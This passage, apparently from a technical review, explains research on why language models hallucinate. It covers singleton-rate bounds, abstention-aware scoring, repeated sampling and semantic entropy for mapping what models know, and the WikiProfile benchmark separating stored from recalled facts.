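Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives the statements it accepts and their share of the training text.

The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately.

- **Accepting an error.** Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
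- **Rejecting a valid statement.** Let w be the share of the training text that the model rejects. Training text is half of the test, so these statements add w/2 to err_iiv. The model generates rejected statements with a total probability of at least w − δ. At most |V|/|E| of that can go to valid statements, since there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest goes to errors.

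Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

The inequality can be nearly tight, as an example with one birthday shows. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, and we ignore the option of answering "I don't know", the model gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It misjudges all of the valid half of the test and none of the other half, so err_iiv is 1/2. It accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The inequality therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

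A yes-or-no question, by contrast, has only one possible error, so |V|/|E| is at least 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound. For multiple choice, Kalai and colleagues prove separately that a model that cannot tell two options apart has an error rate of at least 50%. The remaining answers are lucky guesses, which the theory counts as valid.

Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the accepted statements had too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down would improve the model's predictions, and training would already have made that change. A small δ is a weak form of calibration, though it concerns the probabilities of whole statements, not any confidence the model expresses.

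The inequality covers every kind of error, including those inside the epistemic boundary. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the word in the prompt gave it all the information it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the one D. To isolate errors of ignorance, the theory needs a further assumption about the facts themselves.

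### Counting the facts that appear once

The assumption is that some facts are *arbitrary*, meaning that no pattern connects them. Knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. In the formal version, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of the others.

For such facts, Kalai and colleagues define the *singleton rate* as

sr = |S| / N

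where S is the set of questions that the training text answers exactly once and N is the number of training examples. Suppose a tiny training set has ten statements about birthdays: six about Einstein, two about Ada Lovelace, and one each about two town councillors. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. It is a share of statements and not of people, since the councillors are two of the four people mentioned.

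The singleton rate matters because it estimates how much the training text left out. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the ten statements at random, the other nine will mention the same person unless the removed statement is about a councillor, which happens 20% of the time. So about 20% of further statements from the same source should be about somebody new. This estimate is crude with ten statements but good with millions.

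The predicted errors are therefore about people who never appeared in the training text. The councillors are used only to estimate how many such people to expect. When the text would continue with a date for one of these people, a calibrated base model also gives a date, and it is almost always wrong.

The theorem adds corrections to this estimate. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

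where m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, which for birthdays is 364. Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, 20 million of which concern people whose birthday it gives only once. The singleton rate is 0.20, the second term is 0.0055 and the third is 0.0146. The error rate on birthday questions is then at least 18.0% minus δ, provided that people come up in questions as often as they do in the text.

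Kalai and colleagues also describe a perfectly calibrated learner that comes close to this limit. It memorises every date it has read and picks a date at random for everybody else. In the example, its error rate would be at most 20.1%. However, the theorem is informative only with a lot of data. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone is 0.90, which would cancel out almost any singleton rate.

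For arbitrary facts, repetition in the training text determines how much lies outside an ideal learner's knowledge boundary. Anyone who has the text can estimate this amount without querying the model. When the text repeats every fact of a kind, as it does with the capitals of countries, the singleton rate is near zero and the theorem predicts no errors. The estimate is only a total, so finding out whether the text contained a particular fact requires searching for it, as Gu and colleagues did for the nanochat models.

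Training on more text does not necessarily reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala (2023) presented an earlier version of the theory, without prompts or abstention, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They point out that in many kinds of data, a constant share of items appears exactly once, however large the collection grows. Their example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and why. If half of these facts appear exactly once in the training data, about half of the posts that a calibrated model generates will be made up.

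### How well the count predicts errors

An ideal learner needs to see a fact only once, but real models, such as the nanochat ones, often fail to retain facts in their training data. The singleton rate is therefore a minimum for their error rate, not a prediction of it.

Invented references show the same gap. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear on several web pages and few are singletons. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is no statistical need for models to make up titles, yet models have been notorious for it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised 2026 *Nature* version of the 2025 paper, suggests that the network may be the cause, since it stores titles less reliably than a database would. This explanation is reasonable, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee that a model has stored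 the facts reliably.

The theorem also makes the simplifying assumptions that the training text has no errors, that each fact is worded in only one way, and that questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail, which is plausible for mistakes in the text. But where the assumption that facts are arbitrary fails, errors may be less frequent, because patterns make facts easier to guess. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model might hallucinate less about people who eat predictable lunches. Few real facts are as patternless as birthdays. For example, a model can use a person's surname to help guess where they were born, or their job title to help guess their degree.

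Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models small enough to control. They used 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, to train models that choose each item based on the one before it. By changing how often facts repeated, they raised the share that appeared once (the singleton rate) from 0 to 100%. The rate of false output rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0 to about 50%. The singleton rate alone would suggest a rate twice as high, but the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

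Miao and Kearns also trained four older language models on invented biographies, about 28% of which were singletons in one run. Late in training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times, which cut the false output of the smallest model, T5-Small, by about 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed level, whereas it would have kept improving slightly without the repetition. The repeated examples made the model overconfident about a few biographies, so it generated those more often and unfamiliar ones less. Nothing suggests that it became better at recognising its epistemic boundary. Late repetition increased false output in both GPT-2 models, so the effect also depends on the type of model.

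A later theoretical paper, *Innovation* (2026), gives a bound that does not involve calibration. It starts from the share of a model's output that was absent from the training data. If true facts are rare among the statements the model has not seen, and each unseen statement is equally likely to be true, nearly all of this new output must be false. For example, with at most 1,000 true facts and a million unseen statements, there is at least a 99% probability that at least 90% of the new output is false. This is closer to a count of answers beyond the boundary, because it starts with output the model had no source for and then bounds how much of it is wrong.

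### Why a deployed model can avoid these errors

The theorem allows an assistant to say "I don't know" whenever someone asks about a person missing from its training text. In the birthday example, the training text gives dates for such people about 20% of the time. The assistant would move all of that probability to "I don't know", which raises δ to about 0.20. This cancels the singleton rate, so the lower bound on errors falls below zero. The theorem rules out a model that closely matches the probabilities of its training text and still makes no errors on arbitrary facts. It is compatible with a model having an internal sign of its ignorance, since a base model that detected that a name was new would still have to continue the text with a date.

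Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with Xu and colleagues' proof that hallucination is inevitable, because under their definition "I don't know" is not always a valid answer.

Some evidence suggests that post-training makes models less calibrated. Before post-training, the probabilities GPT-4 gave to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, and afterwards the match was worse. This supports the theory only indirectly, because choosing among four options is very different from writing freely.

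### When a guess is worth making

If post-training can teach a model to abstain, something else must explain why assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the way tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. This is also true for a model with web search whenever the search finds nothing.

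Their remedy is to state a *confidence target* t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t.

| Target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at p = 0.8 | Expected score at p = 0.95 |
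|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 |
| t = 0.9 | 9 | 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 | 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 |

A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when t is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioural calibration*. A tester can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers at several values of t, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. Some school exams have long used penalties for wrong answers. The new element is telling the model the penalty, so that the same model can be more cautious in one setting than in another.

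However, the penalty applies only to wrong answers, so a lucky guess beyond the boundary still earns full marks. Models A and B from the earlier example each gave 32 wrong answers, while A gave 56 right answers and B gave 30. At t = 0.5, A scores 24 and B scores −2. At t = 0.9, they score −232 and −258. A stays 26 points ahead at every target, although it answered far more questions outside its boundary.

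Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in June 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale and could give "I don't know" partial credit, but its instructions to graders suggest 3 or 4 points for an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

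The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This safeguard reduced errors but also reduced accuracy for all four models. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score, whether or not the prompt stated the penalty. When the prompt stated penalties of 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

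According to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the safeguard helps at every stated penalty, including zero. But at zero, the models were prompted never to abstain and the safeguard only picked the better of the two answers, so that result doesn't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

A comparison of two smaller OpenAI models says more about the boundary. The figures are percentages of the SimpleQA questions.

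| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With no rule stated, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. Its extra answers covered about 62% of the questions but added only about 6 percentage points to its accuracy, so roughly one in eleven was right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given freely. Most of its abstentions were therefore on questions it could not answer. But one in eleven is more than blind guessing would achieve on names or dates, so some of those questions probably lay inside its boundary.

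The claim that scoring makes models guess is less certain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but do not separate them by experiment. It proposes comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer either kind, but the honest reply differs. Leaderboard pressure also has limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its ordinary SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's.

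## Repeated questioning: a map of what five models do not know

Training text shows only what a model could have learned, so a tester has to question the model to find out what it did learn. One answer is weak evidence, because a right answer may be a lucky guess and a wrong one a slip. The tester can therefore sample many answers to the same question and calculate the share that are right. This share estimates the probability P(a | q), which the formal definition of a knowledge boundary compares with a threshold.

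### Grading facts by the share of right answers

The method comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), which studies what happens when a model trains on facts that are new to it. To separate new facts from familiar ones, Gekhman and colleagues put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in ten different prompts, each beginning with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions and their answers. For each prompt, they collected 16 sampled answers and one *greedy* answer, produced by always picking the most probable token. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the facts into four categories.

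| Category | Rule | Share of facts | Right after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All greedy answers right | 24% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers right | 23% | 69.9% |
| WeaklyKnown | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | 12.1% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% | 1.0% |

The last column tests the categories. Nobody has an independent record of what a model knows, so Gekhman and colleagues trained the model further on other facts and checked whether its later answers fitted the labels. The figures in the table are for training on MaybeKnown facts. After this training, the model could still answer almost none of the Unknown questions. When the labels were based on fewer than ten prompts, it later answered more of the supposedly unknown questions, so some of those labels must have been wrong.

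The study's main finding is that the model got more test questions wrong as it learned Unknown facts, which it learned more slowly than the others. After long training on Unknown facts alone, it answered 55.8% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after equally long training on HighlyKnown facts. Gekhman and colleagues call this an increase in hallucination. Under the epistemic-boundary definition, wrong answers to the HighlyKnown questions are ordinary errors, because the model could answer those questions before the extra training.

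In another experiment, Gekhman and colleagues used training data in which half the facts were Unknown and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". Without the replacement, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. With it, the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

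### Eight answers to each question

In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler version of the method to far more facts. Their question bank covers 791,060 mostly obscure facts from the Arabic Wikipedia of July 2025. For each fact, GLM-5.2, which they did not test, wrote one question in Arabic and one in English, and recorded the gold answer and the sentence that supports it. They tested five models with public weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

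Each model answered every question eight times in each language. A program marked an answer right if it contained the gold answer or an accepted alternative spelling and no sign of doubt. A fact is *known* if at least 75% of the answers are right, *weak* if at least 25% are, and *unknown* otherwise. With eight usable answers, known means six or more right, weak means two to five, and unknown means one or none.

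One of Gekhman and colleagues' questions is about the capital of Toledo District in Belize, which is Punta Gorda. Suppose a model answers "Belmopan" (the national capital) four times, "San Ignacio" twice, "Punta Gorda" once, and "I don't know, perhaps Punta Gorda" once. The hedged answer doesn't count, so one answer in eight is right, and the fact is unknown to this model. If hedged answers counted, the share would be 25% and the label would be weak. Under Gekhman and colleagues' rule, one right answer would be enough to classify the fact as known.

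Most of the facts were unknown to each model, from 67.2% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93.0% for Llama-3.1-8B in Arabic. Popularity made only a modest difference. Even in the tenth of the bank with the most page views, at least 58% of facts were unknown to each model. Larger model size raised the share of known facts more than it reduced the share of unknown ones. In Arabic, 12.9% of the facts were known to Gemma-4-31B, about twice the 6.5% known to Gemma-4-12B, but 83.1% were still unknown to the larger model.

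Letting a model write out its reasoning before answering moved the boundary slightly. For Gemma-4-12B, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. On a subset of the bank, gpt-oss-120B's known share in Arabic rose from 11.5% at its lowest effort setting to 16.1% at its highest, where it wrote about twenty times as much reasoning. The 16.1% figure is probably too high, because it excludes questions on which most attempts ran out of space.

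Aijaz and colleagues also report that at least 98.8% of the reasoning on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. A high share is expected, since a fact with eight usable answers counts as unknown only if at least seven of them are wrong. Their comparison of how much the models reasoned about known and unknown facts doesn't depend on the definition in this way. Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B wrote about twice as much on unknown facts as on known ones, while Qwen3.6-35B wrote about the same amount on both.

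The models rarely abstained after the extra reasoning. Without reasoning, Gemma-4-12B gave wrong answers without hedging to 90.3% of the Arabic questions, and abstained or hedged on only 1.1%. Other models expressed doubt more often, but the rate depended heavily on the language. The table gives the share of unknown facts for which at least one of the eight answers contained a sign of doubt.

| Model | Arabic | English |
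|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

A test of abstention in one language may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in another.

### Do models lack the same facts?

Aijaz and colleagues compared models' gaps two at a time using the *Jaccard index*, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For models from different families, the index was 0.75 to 0.91 for unknown facts and 0.16 to 0.61 for known facts. The study takes its title from this result.

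However, large sets overlap a great deal by chance. If two models each lack 80 of 100 facts and their gaps are unrelated, they will lack 64 of the same facts on average, which gives an index of 64/96, or 0.67. They will both know 4, for an index of 4/36, or 0.11. If they instead lack 74 of the same facts, the index for unknown facts is 74/86, or 0.86. They must then both know 14 facts, so the index for known facts is 14/26, or 0.54. Both of these values fall within the study's ranges, and both reflect ten more shared facts than chance would produce, so they differ only because the sets differ in size.

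The overlap of unknown facts was 1.1 to 1.6 times the study's chance baseline, and the overlap of known facts was 5 to 12 times the baseline. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that known facts overlap more strongly relative to chance, but say that their claim is about absolute overlap. Absolute overlap is what matters for reusing one model's map for another. For models from different families, 76–99% of the facts unknown to one model were also unknown to the other, which is 4 to 22 percentage points better than assuming that every fact is unknown.

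Aijaz and colleagues suggest that the models share gaps because the web text they trained on has gaps. This is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. Faulty questions could also contribute to the apparent gaps, since a wrong gold answer would make every model's correct response count as an error. A check of 1,500 gold answers against their supporting sentences found no contradictions. But in 12.1% of cases the sentence did not fully settle the answer, so some of those questions may have had other acceptable answers.

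### One answer, or none

Generating eight answers to each of 1.58 million questions takes a lot of computing, so Aijaz and colleagues tested how well fewer answers would predict the eight-answer label. When they used only one answer and it was wrong, the eight-answer label was "unknown" 91–97% of the time. For comparison, labeling every fact unknown would have been right 71–88% of the time.

If each question is asked only once, "unknown" just means "wrong", and the map of the boundary becomes a count of errors. Wrong answers match unknown facts so closely here because the facts are obscure. Suppose a model always fails on unknown facts, fails half the time on weak ones and never fails on known ones. On a bank of 85 unknown, 5 weak and 10 known facts, it gives 87.5 wrong answers on average, and 97% of them concern unknown facts. On a bank of 30 unknown, 30 weak and 40 known facts, it averages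 45 wrong answers, and only 67% concern unknown facts. A single error on an everyday question is therefore much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the fact.

Telling known facts from weak ones takes more answers. Among known and weak facts, the label based on one answer matched the label based on eight only 57–79% of the time, while the label based on four matched it 88–94% of the time. Aijaz and colleagues therefore recommend asking every question once and repeating only those the model first answers correctly. For Gemma-4-12B, this would cut the time needed on a machine with eight graphics processors from about 39 hours to about 7.

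They also simulated a system that uses a first answer as a gate and replies only if that answer is right. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, the gate cut flat wrong answers from 90.3% to 1.6% and lowered accuracy only from 8.5% to 6.9%. But the gate checks the first answer against the gold answer, which a deployed system would not have, so these figures describe an ideal gate.

A linear probe trained on labelled examples could replace the gold answer. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, showed that a probe can estimate a model's knowledge before the model writes anything. Their probe reads the activations at the end of a name, such as "Napoleon", and predicts the share of questions about that subject that the model will answer correctly. Its predictions correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7 with the actual shares, compared with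 about 0.3 for the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page.

Aijaz and colleagues trained similar probes on the activations at the last token of the prompt, using 5,000 facts for each of three models. The probes separated known from unknown facts with an AUC of 0.95 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.92 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.89 for Gemma-4-31B. The task was easier than real use because half the facts were known, half were unknown and none were weak, and the model had never answered the unknown ones correctly.

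It is also unclear how much of this signal concerns the model's own knowledge, because some kinds of question are harder than others and a predictor can learn which from the question text. Aijaz and colleagues found that question length and page popularity alone gave an AUC of at most 0.60, but they did not report how well a predictor could do with the full text. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) compared a predictor that saw only the question text with a probe, using trivia questions. The text-only predictor beat the probe for five of six models, by 0.852 to 0.804 for Llama 3.1 8B.

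The probe outperformed the text predictor when Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues applied both, without retraining, to questions about birth years, cities and Olympic medals. On cities, for example, the probe scored 0.880 for Llama 3.3 70B, against 0.672 for the text predictor. This is good evidence that activations contain some information about the model's chances of answering correctly that the question text lacks. But the probe was close to chance on school-level maths problems, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that such probes work less well when a model reasons at length before answering.

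### Measuring agreement without gold answers

A user who asks a real question usually has no gold answer, but can still check whether repeated answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed the best-known way to do this. *Entropy* measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over its possible outcomes. Applied to exact wording, it would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different outcomes, so Farquhar and colleagues first group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. The *semantic entropy* of a question x is then

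SE(x) = − Σ P(c | x) · log P(c | x)

where the sum runs over the groups c, and P(c | x) is the probability that an answer falls into group c. In the simplest version, this is the share of sampled answers in the group. The table applies that version, with natural logarithms, to four possible sets of answers about Toledo District. It puts the hedged answer from the earlier example in the same group as the plain "Punta Gorda".

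| Eight answers | Label by share of right answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Punta Gorda 8 | known | 0 |
| Punta Gorda 5, Belmopan 3 | weak | 0.66 |
| Belmopan 4, San Ignacio 2, Punta Gorda 2 (1 hedged) | unknown | 1.04 |
| Belmopan 8 | unknown | 0 |

In the third row, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the entropy is 0.5 · log 2 + 2 · 0.25 · log 4 = 1.04. Eight different answers would give the maximum entropy, log 8 = 2.08.

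Farquhar and colleagues tested the measure on trivia, general knowledge, life science and arithmetic questions, sampling ten answers to each question. Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. The grouping can go wrong, as when a model dated the launch of a television service once to 1998 and twice to 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different answers and flagged a hallucination. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) adds that a small sample may miss some of the meanings a model could produce.

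The first and last rows of the table show a more basic limit. A model that always answers "Belmopan" has the same entropy as one that always gives the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately exclude consistent errors, which they attribute to other causes, such as misconceptions in the training data. They aim to detect *confabulations*, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed.

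Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the wrong greedy answer. Semantic entropy separated other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but for self-consistent errors the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than chance. Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones.

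High agreement can be misleading on harder questions too. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers per question on a four-option science test. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on some questions, and that answer was wrong for 48% of them. Part of the agreement came from a preference for options in certain positions. Reasoning also seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, gave two Qwen3 models five tests of maths and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Neither study tested open questions about facts, so the results may differ there.

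A repeated wrong answer may be within the model's epistemic boundary or beyond it, and the repetition doesn't show which. The training data may include several sources that name Belmopan as the district's capital, in which case the answer has support. Or the model may have no information about the district and name the national capital by default, without grounds. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. Counting right answers doesn't distinguish them either, since both get the label "unknown".

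A second model may help detect errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Adding a second model's activations to a probe improved the detection of such self-consistent errors in every test. Aijaz and colleagues found that two models can lack the same fact, but these results suggest that such models can still answer differently.

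Some researchers nevertheless use agreement to draw the boundary. *KA2L* (2026) labels a question known if its semantic entropy is below a cut-off and unknown otherwise, so a consistent error would count as knowledge. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, automate the search for the boundary with a program that writes new questions and learns from the entropy of the answers, computed from token probabilities. They place questions such as "Are there limits to human creativity?" beyond the boundary, but the entropy there is high because many answers are reasonable, regardless of what the model knows.

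### How firm the labels are

The method does not determine where the cut-offs should lie. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter without Harming LLM?* (2025) also builds on Gekhman and colleagues' categories, but divides facts into those a model always, sometimes or never gets right. Aijaz and colleagues class a fact with seven right answers out of eight as known and a fact with one as unknown, while this rule classes both as "MaybeKnown". The lower cut-off has little effect on the bank as a whole, because 91–98% of the unknown facts had no right answers. Whether those facts are absent from the weights or present but inaccessible is a separate question.

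The weak label is the least stable. Aijaz and colleagues drew eight new answers from Gemma-4-12B for each of 5,004 facts. The label stayed the same for 98.9% of unknown facts and 93.3% of known facts, but for only 59.6% of weak ones. Some of this instability is unavoidable with eight answers. If a model gets a fact right 25% of the time in the long run, it will give at most one right answer in 37% of sets of eight, and the fact will then look unknown. More answers would make the label more stable, but the fact would still be at the cut-off.

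Weak facts are also the hardest to interpret. A model may have learned the fact and recall it unreliably, or it may be guessing among a few candidates. If a model purely guessed on a yes-or-no question, the fact would be labeled weak 82% of the time and known 14% of the time. Guessing is less likely to produce these labels on open questions, but it still can. A model that answers "Egypt" whenever someone asks where an Arab writer was born would appear to know the birthplace of every Egyptian writer. Repeating the question filters out lucky guesses that vary from one answer to the next, but not those that come from a fixed habit.

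The way the tester asks also has some effect. Temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, seems to matter little. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested four models on 1,094 questions about obscure facts, and the share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point between no randomness and a common high setting. Wording is a bigger concern. *Know2Guess* (2026) points out that a single prompt mixes up what a model has stored with how well it follows instructions. Aijaz and colleagues used only one prompt format, while Gekhman and colleagues used ten.

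Grading can shift the boundary more than any of these choices. In a pilot with 200 English questions, the number of known facts rose from 6 to 30 when Aijaz and colleagues added alternative names for the gold answers. Even with those names, two language models that regraded samples of the answers disagreed with the grading program on an estimated 4.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 13.4% of gpt-oss-120B's. Usually the program had rejected an answer that the regrading model accepted, so the true share of unknown facts is probably somewhat lower than reported. The different error rates also make comparisons between models uncertain. Gpt-oss-120B lost the most credit to grading errors, though it already had the smallest share of unknown facts in English.

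## Stored but not recalled: WikiProfile and hidden knowledge

A model that keeps getting a question wrong may never have learned the answer, or it may have stored the answer in a form the question does not retrieve. Aijaz and colleagues label both cases "unknown" in their map of obscure facts. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the question differently, give the model more help, or examine its internal activations.

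### Two meanings of "knows"

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) define storage and recall separately in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* One of their example facts is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A *direct question* asks for the name that comes later in the source text, as in "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" A *reverse question* asks for the earlier name, as in "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"

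The model answers each question eight times without tools, and another language model marks the answers. If c answers to question q are right and i are wrong, the question's grade is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

The grade ignores abstentions and partly correct answers, which are rare. The two definitions compare it with a threshold τ, set at 0.5:

- A model **encodes** a fact if g(q) > τ for *at least one* prompt that resembles its training text. Calderon and colleagues use two such prompts. One is the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer, and the other adds a question to the same passage.
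- A model **knows** a fact if g(q) > τ for *every* one of four ordinary questions. Two are direct and two are reverse, and the wording differs within each pair.

Suppose a model reads an article on Oasis up to the words "played their first gig at" and completes the sentence correctly seven times out of eight. It also gets both direct questions right, but it answers one of the reverse questions with "the Stone Roses" six times and "Oasis" twice. It scores 0.25 on that question, so the model encodes the fact but does not know it.

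Encoding is a testable version of the parametric boundary described earlier, and knowledge is a version of the outward boundary. A model that fails both encoding prompts may therefore still store the fact.

Calderon and colleagues measure encoding with *thinking* switched off, so the model answers without first writing out its reasoning. Otherwise it might infer the answer from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there where new bands played. They measure knowledge both with thinking off and with it on, which gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for four of the models.

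| Profile | Meaning | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, known without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 36.2 | 10.4 |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, known only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 |
| Recall failure | Encoded, not known either way | 10.9 | 12.2 | 31.6 | 28.9 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 56.7 |
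| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, known only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

A sixth combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but fails both encoding prompts, occurred in at most about 0.5% of cases. Calderon and colleagues attribute it to noise and leave it out.

### What the models store and fail to recall

The benchmark, *WikiProfile*, contains 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding prompts, the four ordinary questions, and a multiple-choice version of each ordinary question. Gemini 2.5 Pro selected the facts and wrote the questions, then used web search to discard questions with more than one acceptable answer. Thirteen models gave more than four million answers in total.

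GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall, rather than storage, is now the main obstacle for the strongest models. This conclusion depends little on the threshold, since even at τ = 0.99 these models encoded nearly all the facts, and a stricter threshold made recall failures more prominent.

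The size of the gap depends on the definitions, because encoding requires one success and knowledge requires four. GPT-5 got both direct questions right for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions right for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. It could therefore answer the direct questions for about half of the encoded facts that it did not "know". A user who asked only where Oasis first played would not notice a failure on the reverse questions.

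The encoding figure may also be somewhat high, since the opening of an article contains hints. Calderon and colleagues chose answers that are hard to guess from the passage, and Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, encoded only 14% of the facts when tested with the same prompts. This shows that a weak model usually can't guess the answers from the passages, but a stronger model can make better use of the hints.

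Obscurity affects recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited fifth of pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. A wrong answer about something obscure is therefore weaker evidence of missing knowledge in Gemini 3 Pro than in a small model.

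Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for almost every model when it had to produce the answer itself. They were no harder when the model chose from four options, and nine of the thirteen models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that models store the link in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. This reading is reasonable unless the wrong options were easier to rule out in the reverse questions.

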